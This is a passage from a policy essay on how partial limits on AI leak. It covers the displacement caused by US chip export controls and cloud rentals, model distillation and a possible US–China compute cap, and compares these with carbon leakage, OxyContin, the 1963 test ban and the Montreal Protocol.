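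Hasty drafting may have contributed to this gap, but the delay in closing it did more damage. Former officials told Allen that the government knew by December 2022 that the A800 and H800 would defeat the policy's purpose, but it did not change the limits until ten months later.

### The 2023 revision and the H20

On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, as Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* reported, and added a limit on performance density, a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. The density limit was meant to stop an obvious workaround, combining several small chips that are each below the TPP limit.

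Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) interpreted the revision as a message to chip designers not to bother making a high-performance chip for China, because "the rules will catch up," but Nvidia had new designs within weeks.

Under the new rule, a chip needed clearance if its TPP was at least 2,400 and its density at least 1.6, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 3.2. *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (Chiao, 2023) gives these figures and mentions a rumoured H20 chip with 148 trillion operations a second. That gives a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368, about 1% below the 2,400 limit. The H20 uses the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as the H100, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, which is below the 3.2 limit. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent* described the new chips as "perfectly straddling the line".

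BIS now limited processing but not memory or the links between chips. Nvidia built the H20 with 96 gigabytes of memory, readable at 4.0 terabytes a second, and restored the full link speed of 900 gigabytes a second, according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA introduces new product line for China adhering to US export regulations*. Memory speed matters most when a trained model is generating an answer, because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each new token.

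The relative harm of the displaced activity, *h*, therefore depends on what the buyer does with the chip. In training, where processing power is usually the constraint, an H20 does about 15% of the work of an H100, so *h* is about 0.15 per chip. In inference, when a model writes answers, memory is often the constraint, and an H20 may do a fifth more work than an H100, which would make *h* about 1.2. The 2023 rule limited training much better than the 2022 rule did, but it did little about inference, which became more important soon afterwards as developers began to let models reason for longer.

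Later changes came from the US government rather than from chip designers. In April 2025 the Trump administration barred the H20 as well, then promised three months later to license it, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. On 8 December 2025 the administration approved sales of the H200. MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025) puts the H200's TPP at 15,800, against 2,400 for the H20, and CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calls the H200 far more powerful than any other AI chip American firms sell to China. The administration still refused to allow sales of the B30A, a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip made for China.

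The government chose to allow the H200 sales, so they aren't displacement. But the decision makes the effect of the earlier redesigns harder to judge, because a buyer who could get an H200 had little use for a chip that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy the rule.

### Subsidiaries of listed companies

The United States also restricts exports to particular companies, which it names on the Entity List. A subsidiary is legally a separate company, so the Bureau of Industry and Security traditionally had to list each one. When it added the Chinese chip designers Biren and Moore Threads in October 2023, it needed 13 entries to cover the two companies and their subsidiaries, according to Rhodium Group. A company can set up a new subsidiary much faster than a government can investigate and list it.

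BIS published the Affiliates Rule on 30 September 2025 to close this gap. It automatically extends the restrictions on a listed company to any firm in which listed companies together own at least 50%. If one listed company owns 30% of a firm and another owns 20%, the rule covers the firm, but it wouldn't if the second stake were 19%. Ownership is only a proxy for control, and a company can often control a firm with less than half the shares, but finding a trustworthy partner to hold the rest is harder than registering a subsidiary.

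The rule was in force for about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026). Until then, an unlisted subsidiary doesn't face a restriction merely because of who owns it.

The reason for the suspension was trade policy. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce between the two countries. In a matching concession the same week, China suspended its own export controls on 16 American entities for another two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) attributes that decision to the latest round of trade talks. More time for drafting would have made no difference, because American officials had already written a rule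 to close the gap and then reopened it as part of a bargain.

### Renting chips in another country

Since October 2023 the controls have also applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries, so a Chinese firm couldn't simply buy restricted chips for an office in Malaysia. But a data centre in Malaysia could import the chips for itself and sell computing time to the Chinese firm over the internet.

This was lawful because of an old interpretation of the word "export". In January 2009 BIS concluded that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. The gap was more than thirteen years old when the chip controls began. Officials had made a sensible decision about ordinary cloud services and kept it after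 the chips in those data centres became what they most wanted to control.

BIS narrowed the gap on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies that are based in China or have an ultimate parent there. The same applies to the other countries under an American arms embargo and to Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the aim as stopping companies from using remote computing to get round the limits on physical shipments.

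A scandal sped up this rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the affair involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. But officials had been working on the idea for much longer, and both Wiley's lawyers and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* call it long-awaited. As with the underground exemption in 1963, the emergency affected the timing of government action more than the ideas behind it.

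"Significant" means a total TPP above 12 million, which is about 760 H200 chips or 5,100 H20s. At 16-bit precision, the chips would have a peak speed of 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. At 40% of that peak, they would complete 2.6 × 10^22 operations a day.

| Training compute | Time needed at the 12 million TPP limit |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 39 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | About 13 months |
| 10^26 FLOP | Over 10 years |

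The limit therefore lets a Chinese company run models abroad and train small ones, but not train a frontier model at one site. BIS adds together data centres that share work through a network, in case an operator divides the chips among several buildings. It also applies the rule again if an operator later changes whom it serves. Chinese companies could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from unconnected operators, but this would suit separate tasks, such as answering customers' questions, much better than one large training run.

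The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS thinks buyers there might pass them on. It exempts some buyers with an American parent company. A weakness of the headquarters test is that a company can move its headquarters, and the extra licensing also helps with this. A Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and had no Chinese parent might fall outside the test, but a Singapore data centre serving it would probably still need a licence for the chips.

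Under the new rule, data centres that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule may not settle whether earlier deployments were legal. Morrison Foerster's lawyers say that BIS's assertions on this question are "significant but contestable". If BIS is right, some activity that appeared to avoid the controls lawfully in fact violated them.

Smuggling was always a violation. In the best estimate, published by the Center for a New American Security in 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. According to IFP, Huawei also violated the controls by using shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon at the core of a processor. Huawei makes its own AI chips, so the two figures measure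 different things and can't be added together.

### Models that cross the boundary

A country can also get much of the benefit of restricted chips by obtaining a model that someone else trained on them. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule to control the weights of certain advanced models as well as chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule removed most of it, including the category for model weights.

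Open-weight models are the simplest case, because no later rule can take back the copies that people in other countries have downloaded. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained V3 and R1 on chips that Nvidia had adapted to comply with an American rule. It then published the weights, so American companies could use the models. Any limit on who may train a powerful model has this weakness if one capable developer outside the limit publishes its weights.

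Besides reducing the training compute that regulators count, distillation can pass a model's abilities to companies or countries outside the limit, even when the developer keeps the model's weights secret. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic believed they were using the answers to train their own models. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee that month.

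Assuming an average of 2,000 tokens per exchange, the 16 million exchanges contained 32 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 40 trillion in the earlier training example. So a developer needs relatively little text from a stronger model, and at that volume the traffic is hard to tell from ordinary commercial use. The small amount also suggests that distillation can teach an already capable model to reason or program better, but can't replace the broad knowledge it got from pretraining.

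Both companies' complaints deserve some caution, because they come from competitors who also favour stricter controls. Opening accounts under false names breaks the provider's terms and may break other laws, but it doesn't break the chip controls, which apply to hardware and not to a model's answers. Anthropic argued that its findings strengthen the case for those controls, since large-scale distillation also takes chips. That is a fair point, although a student model needs far fewer chips than its teacher did.

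### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China have not agreed to limit AI, but they have started to talk about it. Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington and set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The agreement has two parts:

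- a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November;
- a channel through which each government can contact the other about AI incidents.

Neither part of the U.S.-China agreement restricts any company or model, so there is no limit yet to sidestep. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

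The US and Chinese governments use different names for the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House's text uses "SI" throughout, and the Chinese State Council's uses "AI". This difference is harmless while the two sides are only talking. But if a treaty limited "super intelligence", one side could read the term as covering all AI and the other as covering only systems nobody has built yet.

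It is hard to establish whether the dialogue met in November as planned, because there is no clear public record of a session separate from that month's meeting between Trump and Xi. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the presidents' next meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The agreement on "minimum guardrails" in that headline has no published details. Bessent afterwards described a more specific understanding, that humans should always take part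 in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the summit also left large disagreements over AI chips and export controls unresolved. BIS's new rule on renting chips abroad took effect on the day of the meeting.

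### Developers outside a two-country limit

If the dialogue produced a limit on training that bound only the United States and China, it would leave out Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Naver and LG in South Korea, among others. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, so whether the limit covered it would depend on how the negotiators defined its scope.

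If the limit applied to territory, an American company could avoid it by moving its training to a data centre in the Persian Gulf. The company would still be covered if the limit applied to companies and everything they own, as the November chip rule does with Chinese companies. But its staff and investors could leave for an independent company in a third country, which would be displacement in the strict sense. A French laboratory's decision to continue its existing plans would not count as displacement, just as the French nuclear tests did not.

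Voluntary limits already raise a similar worry. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in the company's AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also scaled back. Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). A pause by two companies reduces their lead and may shift customers to their competitors, although it doesn't cause a competitor to train a model it was already planning.

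This fear makes an agreement both harder to reach and easier to sidestep. Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared AI valuable for global competition, which makes strong joint action very difficult.

### How many developers matter?

The case for a short list is that very few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. The chip in the earlier example of a 90-day training run completes 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour. If it rents for $2 an hour, the cost of one training run is as follows.

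| Training compute | Chip-hours | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | $14 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | $140 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 690 million | $1.4 billion |

Failed runs, experiments and staff would add much to these figures. If leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, as David Sacks has suggested, only the largest technology companies, a few heavily funded laboratories and some governments could train one. Most of those are American or Chinese. A limit on just the United States and China could therefore cover nearly all the most advanced training, even though it left out more than 190 countries.

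Non-signatories would also depend on the signatories for chips, whereas France and China could build and test nuclear bombs without anyone's permission. According to MUFG, the United States and its allies in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have enormous advantages in designing and making chips. If Washington wanted to stop a training run in a third country, it could refuse to license the hardware, and it already requires licences for five countries that it doesn't regard as enemies. It would need its allies' help, and the history of the A800 suggests that the first version of the control would need correcting.

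The argument is weaker when the danger comes from a fixed level of ability. If efficiency triples every year, as in the earlier examples, matching a model that costs $1.4 billion today would cost about $150 million after two years and $50 million after three. Many companies and some university consortia could pay that. They could pay less if they started from an open-weight model or distilled a better one.

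How long a short list works therefore depends on its purpose. It could cover the first models with a dangerous new ability as long as training at the frontier costs billions. It would cover other people's copies for perhaps two or three years, or less if somebody published the weights.

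## Is an agreement with gaps better than none?

A limit that bound only the United States and China would leave gaps, and so would a limit on training compute or on public releases. Any of these limits could still be worth having if little activity moved through the gaps, or if the activity that moved did less harm. Nobody has measured this for AI, but researchers have measured it for crime, carbon emissions and drugs.

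### How much activity usually moves

Criminologists have studied displacement the longest, mostly in projects that make a particular crime harder to commit in one place, for example with better locks or lighting. Critics often say that these projects simply send thieves elsewhere. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations containing 574 separate checks for side effects. They found displacement in 26% of the checks. In 27% they found the opposite, a fall in crime that the project hadn't targeted.

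The 26% measures how often some crime moved, not how much, so it is not a displacement ratio. If half the prevented crime had moved in each of those cases and none in the rest, the average *d* would be about 0.13. Guerette and Bowers could compare amounts in only 13 studies. When crime moved to other areas in those studies, the increase there tended to be smaller than the project's reduction. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* warns that many of the 102 evaluations had designs too weak for a confident answer. It is fairly safe to conclude that crime moves less than the critics expect, but not to estimate the amount.

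Climate economists do estimate the ratio directly. An emissions trading scheme makes companies in one region buy permits for the carbon dioxide they emit, so some production may shift to places without a scheme. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, combined 25 modelling studies and found an average leakage of 27%, or a *d* of 0.27. The estimates ranged from −8% to 90%. An earlier meta-analysis by Branger and Quirion found an average of 14%. In the 2026 study, estimated leakage fell by almost five percentage points for every extra tenth of world emissions that a scheme covered.

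Observed leakage looks different from modelled leakage. Economists who examined trade in goods after the schemes began found no significant shift, partly because the European Union gave free permits to the industries most likely to leave. But companies in China's pilot schemes did move investment to regions without a scheme, even though the carbon price averaged only about $5 a tonne. The trade studies may have been done too early to detect such moves, because a new factory takes years to show up in trade figures.

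### The OxyContin reformulation

The American painkiller OxyContin releases a large dose of the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours. People who misused it crushed the pill to get the whole dose at once. In 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, introduced a version that is hard to crush or dissolve and withdrew the old one. Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40%.

The change happened everywhere at once, so there were no unaffected states to compare. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) instead compares states where many people had misused OxyContin with states where few had. The two groups had almost the same rate of heroin deaths until 2010, but from 2011 the rate rose much faster in the high-misuse states. Each percentage-point drop in OxyContin misuse led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Alpert and colleagues calculate that the new pill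 may explain up to 80% of the national rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013.

Heroin use was already rising slightly before 2010, and other researchers have raised this as an objection. But the earlier rise doesn't explain why deaths suddenly accelerated that year, or why they accelerated most where OxyContin misuse had been common.

In a small survey that Alpert and colleagues cite, 33% of 153 OxyContin users had replaced it with other drugs, mostly heroin, and only 3% had stopped misusing drugs. If both percentages refer to the whole sample, about nine in ten of those who gave up OxyContin switched to another drug, so *d* was about 0.9. The respondents were probably more dependent than most users, so the true figure may be lower.

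Total overdose deaths didn't change measurably in the first few years, because the extra heroin deaths roughly cancelled the deaths that the new pill prevented. In the formula, *dh* was about 1. But Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the data to 2017 and found that the reformulation caused 4.7 additional overdose deaths per 100,000 people that year in a state whose earlier misuse rate was one standard deviation higher.

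Most of these deaths involved fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid. The new customers had enlarged the illegal market, and dealers began adding fentanyl to heroin as a cheap filler. It later turned up in cocaine too. Powell and Pacula found no sign in treatment admissions that fewer patients were becoming dependent in the first place, as people had also hoped.

The relative harm of the displaced activity, *h*, therefore grew after the activity moved. An evaluation that ended in 2013 would have found the policy harmless overall, but four more years of data reversed that finding.

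### Why AI might be different

The low figures for crime and carbon may not apply to governments or AI developers. A thief who finds a locked door can often give up and lose little, but a company that has raised billions of dollars to build a better model will look hard for another way. Averages also mean less when there are only a few developers. A city is much safer if 95 of 100 burglars stop, but stopping four of five AI laboratories doesn't remove the danger if the fifth trains a dangerous model.

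The carbon figures also come from rules that raised costs modestly. A ban on large training runs would be much stricter and so might cause more leakage, though Chen and colleagues found almost no link between the carbon price and the amount of leakage. Both fields also mostly measure movement from place to place. Bringing more countries into an agreement helps limit that movement because companies have fewer places to go, but it doesn't stop a company from staying where it is and finding a method that needs less compute.

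The OxyContin case is closer to AI because demand was strong and a substitute was available. But heroin was already on sale, whereas a developer who can't use more compute has to invent the alternative. I expect *d* to be higher for AI than for burglary, but that is a guess based on the incentives.

### Three tests of a partial agreement

By the formula from the opening section, a partial agreement reduces harm if *dh* is below 1. The fentanyl deaths show that *h* can rise, so *dh* has to stay below 1 over years. If a rule stops 100 units of activity and half of that activity moves elsewhere, harm falls by 50 while *h* is 1. If *h* later reaches 3, harm is 50 higher than it would have been without the rule.

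A visibility test checks whether the activity becomes harder to observe. Visibility matters separately because a government that can't see the displaced activity won't notice when *h* rises. The Drug Enforcement Administration tracked legal shipments of oxycodone to every state, but nobody kept such records for heroin, and buyers often didn't know what they were taking. The 1963 treaty also made each nuclear test harder to identify from a distance, although the Joint Chiefs supported it on conditions that included better detection.

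A support test checks whether a partial agreement makes a fuller one more likely. A treaty that reduces harm a little but delays a much better treaty by decades may do more harm than good. Governments usually defend partial agreements as first steps, so the history of the 1963 treaty is useful here.

### Did the 1963 treaty drain support for a full ban?

Americans quickly became much less worried about nuclear weapons in the early 1960s. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did by 1965. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, drew only 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded.

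Kimball and Boese argue in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* that by ending the most visible and offensive part of the arms race, the treaty "unexpectedly tempered public pressure" for a comprehensive ban. The historian Lawrence Wittner likewise writes in Peace and Health Blog's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a nuclear weapons-free world* (2023) that people pushed less hard to stop testing once they no longer feared fallout. Bernard Feld, an arms-control specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom Boyer quotes, wrote in 1975 that the treaty may have been an "ecological blessing" but was "an arms-control disaster".

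To win the Joint Chiefs' support for the treaty, Kennedy also accepted safeguards that strengthened the opponents of a full ban inside the government. The safeguards gave the laboratories money and a guaranteed role just as the movement against testing was falling apart. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission and took part in the White House discussions, later wrote that the Joint Chiefs' support came "at a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament" (Arms Control Wonk, *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty*).

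Seaborg did not oppose the treaty. A summary of his memoir, *Kennedy, Khrushchev, and the test ban*, describes the treaty as a major diplomatic step and says the book ends with a plea for a comprehensive ban.

Others credit the treaty with what came later. Wittner calls it a turning point because it showed that arms control was feasible, and he lists the treaties that followed, from the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the comprehensive ban of 1996. Ploughshares considers it the framework for the comprehensive ban and doubts that today's debate over ratification would be possible without the earlier treaty. Kimball and Boese also call it a precedent. Wittner, Kimball and Boese evidently all think that the treaty weakened the movement but also helped later diplomats.

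Neither effect is easy to prove. Later treaties might have followed anyway, since relations between the superpowers improved after the Cuban crisis. The polls are weak evidence too, because the first figure is from four years before the treaty. Boyer gives several other reasons for the public's loss of interest, including the thaw in the Cold War, enthusiasm for nuclear power and the growing obscurity of nuclear strategy. He also counts the treaty as one of the causes, because it gave the appearance of progress and bombs that exploded underground no longer made the news.

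The treaty probably didn't prevent a full ban in the 1960s. Public pressure peaked between 1958 and 1963, and the negotiators still couldn't agree on inspections. The treaty is more likely to have prevented a ban in the late 1970s, when Carter's negotiators made progress but the public, by Boyer's account, was apathetic. A large movement might have helped Carter overcome his opponents in Washington, though probably not after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

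### Could a compute limit make later progress faster?

The harm test is difficult to apply to AI because the results of displaced activity may be stored and used later. Suppose governments cap the size of training runs for three years. Developers keep buying chips and improving their methods, and when the cap ends they use both in much larger runs than before. Three years of progress could then arrive in a few months, leaving everyone less time to adapt. People who study AI often call this reserve of chips and methods an overhang.

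An example with invented growth rates shows what this depends on. Suppose that, without a cap, the number of chips a developer can use for its largest run grows fourfold a year and training efficiency triples each year. After three years, the largest run would have 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 times as much effective compute (operations multiplied by efficiency) as today's. The table shows what would happen with a cap at today's level, if developers can use all their chips as soon as the cap ends.

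| Yearly growth in chips | Yearly growth in efficiency | Effective compute at the end of the cap | Effective compute just after it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 27 | 1,728 |
| 2 times | 3 times | 27 | 216 |
| 4 times | 4 times | 64 | 4,096 |
| 2 times | 4 times | 64 | 512 |
| 2 times | 6 times | 216 | 1,728 |

If the cap changes neither the growth in chips nor the growth in algorithmic efficiency, developers catch up in a single 64-fold jump. If it speeds up work on algorithms and developers keep buying chips, they end up further ahead than they would have without a cap. But if the cap also halves the growth in chips, efficiency would have to grow sixfold a year, instead of the usual threefold, for developers to catch up. The argument about overhangs is therefore mostly about whether a cap reduces investment in chips more than it speeds up research.

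*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes several ways activity could escape a cap. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the ability to halt AI development, so he has no motive to exaggerate the weaknesses of such a policy. He writes that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand so they can keep using them unmonitored. This would be worse for the agreement than stockpiling chips to use after the limits end, because the cap wouldn't even delay their use.

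Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If officials set the cap at a tenth of the compute that a dangerous model needs today, developers could train such a model under the cap after about 25 months at the lowest rate and 7 months at the highest. He thinks governments would probably also have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months.

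The plan he analyses, based on an agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025, does include research restrictions. It would also move all large groups of chips into monitored data centres, where people could go on running existing models. Allowing this use keeps the economic cost of the restrictions down, but it also gives companies a reason to keep buying chips. Developers could use the same chips for training as soon as the cap ended, though inspectors would at least know how many there were.

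Progress could also move to competitors, a worry Dario Amodei raised about Anthropic's own slowdown. A cap covering both the United States and China would address much of that worry, though not efficiency gains.

### What a leaky limit might buy

The case for a limit with gaps is that even a short delay can be valuable when some later steps are irreversible. Barnett argues that once a developer has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, nobody can verify that every copy is gone. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and normal training leaves copies on many machines. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running the finished model may take only a few. Once the model exists, inspectors may therefore have to watch a huge number of small sites instead of a small number of very large ones.

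Governments could use the extra time to build what a better agreement needs. Tools that detect from a chip's activity whether it is training a model or running one are still prototypes, according to Barnett, and they would have to withstand attacks by states. A delay of a year or two might be enough to make them reliable, but seven months probably wouldn't be.

But some of the conditions for an agreement get worse in the meantime. Barnett expects chips to spread to more owners, society to depend more on AI, and AI companies to gain political influence. He thinks it would be difficult to locate chips that have already spread, and almost impossible to reverse progress in algorithms. By that reasoning, a cap that leads companies to hoard chips does less lasting damage than one that leads them to discover better algorithms.

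Limits can produce information as well as delay, which is why even a critic like Ansari wants to keep compute thresholds for screening. Barnett wants developers to report their models' abilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, and he wants governments to exchange some of this information. He points out that these measures would not stop AI development. That is a political advantage, but it also means that governments could have most of the information without a cap, so the value of information supports reporting duties much more than it supports limits on training.

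### Would AI development become harder to see?

A cap by itself would probably make AI development less visible to governments. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which outsiders can find. If a cap pushed developers to spread their training across many small sites, governments would lose that advantage. Improvements in algorithms are even harder to observe, since they can consist of a few pages of code inside one company.

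Secret government programmes are a special problem because, as Barnett notes, states may refuse to open military data centres or classified research to inspectors. Refusal undermines trust even if they have nothing to hide, because their rivals can't confirm it. He is more optimistic about detecting a secret project through its staff, since only a small number of researchers can advance the frontier and others might notice if many of them disappeared. This safeguard would stop working once AI could do the research itself.

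Reporting duties that also applied below the cap could outweigh these losses. Officials would then learn about activity that is private today, including experiments too small for the cap to restrict. Without these duties, they could know less about the most important research than they did before the agreement.

### Would it build support for a fuller agreement?

For AI, the closest equivalent to ending fallout would be a rule that prevented frightening public incidents but let companies develop the same models internally. The public might reasonably conclude that governments had dealt with the problem. A cap on training compute wouldn't hide the problem in this way, since people would go on using AI and reading about its failures, but it could still give the misleading impression of progress that Boyer describes.

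The concessions made to win support for an agreement may matter more. A government that wanted AI companies or its armed forces to support a training cap might strike a bargain like Kennedy's with the Joint Chiefs, for example by offering public money for research into efficient algorithms or an exemption for military models. Such a deal would widen the gap and give those who benefit from it a reason to defend it.

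On the other hand, an agreement with gaps could create habits and institutions that make the next one easier. Barnett points to the inspections under the START treaties, which the two superpowers accepted despite deep distrust, though only after two decades of negotiating about the same weapons. This is encouraging evidence that rivals can eventually accept inspections, but a model that needs a large data centre today might not need one in twenty years, or even in three.

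### Evidence that would separate the two views

American chip controls are the closest thing to an experiment. Since October 2022 they have restricted Chinese developers far more than American ones, much as the OxyContin change affected some states more than others. If scarce compute leads researchers to find better algorithms, training efficiency should have improved faster in China than in the United States since then. DeepSeek's success with weakened chips fits this prediction, but one company isn't enough to establish a rate. Chinese developers have also learned from American models, which would make their training look more efficient. A fair comparison would need the training compute and test results of many models from both countries, with distilled models counted separately.

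Orders for chips would be the best early sign of an overhang. In carbon markets, researchers found shifts in investment that they couldn't find in trade, so it makes sense to compare what companies buy before and after governments announce a cap. If orders fell sharply, the cap would probably slow progress even after it ended. If orders held steady while companies' existing chips sat partly idle, developers would be waiting for the cap to end.

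The slowdowns at Anthropic and OpenAI allow a smaller test now. Both companies have published figures for pretraining loss. If they also published the compute behind each model, outsiders could estimate whether efficiency improved faster during the slowdown than before it. A voluntary slowdown may not have the same effects as a legal cap, because a company can end it at any time, but a large change in either direction would still be informative.

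Barnett doesn't think governments should wait for conclusive evidence. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until someone trains it, so proof that a limit was necessary might come only after a limit was no longer possible. That is a good argument for measures that impose little burden and are easy to reverse, such as reporting chip stocks and training compute. The argument is weaker for a cap, because if the pessimists about overhangs are right, a cap adopted too early could use up its few months of delay before anyone was ready to use them.

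## Which designs have narrowed the gaps, and at what cost?

Governments have sometimes amended an agreement to close a gap. The strongest example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet light. Industry moved to substitutes that the protocol didn't cover, and governments twice extended it to include them.

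### From CFCs to HFCs

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators because they are neither toxic nor flammable. In the 1970s scientists found that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone, according to *Instantaneous Clear Sky Radiative Forcings of Halogenated Gases* (2023). Governments began with the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which focused on research and left restrictions to later protocols, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) explains. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987, after British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

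The first version of the Montreal Protocol covered five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and three halons, which were used in fire extinguishers. It required rich countries to halve their CFC consumption by 1998. Companies replaced CFCs partly with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do much less damage to ozone, and later with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do essentially none. HFC emissions began to grow in the early 1990s, according to *Cumulative emissions accounting of greenhouse gases due to path independence* (2020).

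The protocol's annexes give figures for a common chemical in each family. The figures compare its ozone damage with that of the same weight of CFC-11, and its warming with that of the same weight of carbon dioxide.

| Chemical | Ozone damage | Warming | Year governments agreed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1 | 10,900 | 1987 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,810 | 1992 |
| HFC-134a | 0 | 1,430 | 2016 |

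This displacement did little harm to the ozone layer. Even if HCFC-22 replaced all CFC-12 tonne for tonne (*d* = 1, *h* = 0.055), ozone damage would fall by more than 94%.

The effect on the climate was less favourable. A tonne of HFC-134a causes only 13% as much warming as a tonne of CFC-12, but demand for cooling was growing. *Young People's Burden* (2016) cites estimates that the protocol will reduce the heat these gases trap by 0.23 watts per square metre this century, and that unrestricted growth in HFCs could add as much as 0.2. That would cancel nearly nine-tenths of the reduction. Some of the growth would come from air conditioners that people would have bought anyway, so not all of it is displacement.

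### Adjustments, amendments and trade

Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets governments tighten the limits on a listed chemical through an "adjustment", without negotiating a new treaty. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before a meeting. If the parties can't reach consensus, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision binds every party, even those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after they receive notice.

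The parties used this power in 1990 to replace the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and again in 1992 to bring the deadline forward to 1996. The 1992 adjustments took effect ten months after the meeting and needed no ratification, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. If a proposed adjustment fails, the old limit stays in force, whereas under the expiry dates Romano recommends for crisis laws, a deadlock would end the rule.

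The Montreal Protocol also multiplies the weight of each chemical by the ozone damage it does per tonne, so a country can't meet its limit by using fewer tonnes of something more destructive. The parties can revise the damage figures as the science improves. A compute threshold has no such weighting.

Adding a new chemical is slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Five years after the original treaty, the parties agreed to limit HCFCs, but they took 29 years to agree to limit HFCs, in the Kigali Amendment of October 2016. HFCs don't harm ozone, so the parties first had to agree to use an ozone treaty to protect the climate.

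The Kigali Amendment came into force on 1 January 2019. Most rich countries had to cut HFC consumption by 10% that year and must cut it by 85% by 2036. China and most other developing countries had to freeze theirs in 2024 and must cut it by 80% by 2045. India and a few others, mostly in the Gulf, have until 2028 to freeze and until 2047 to cut by 85%.

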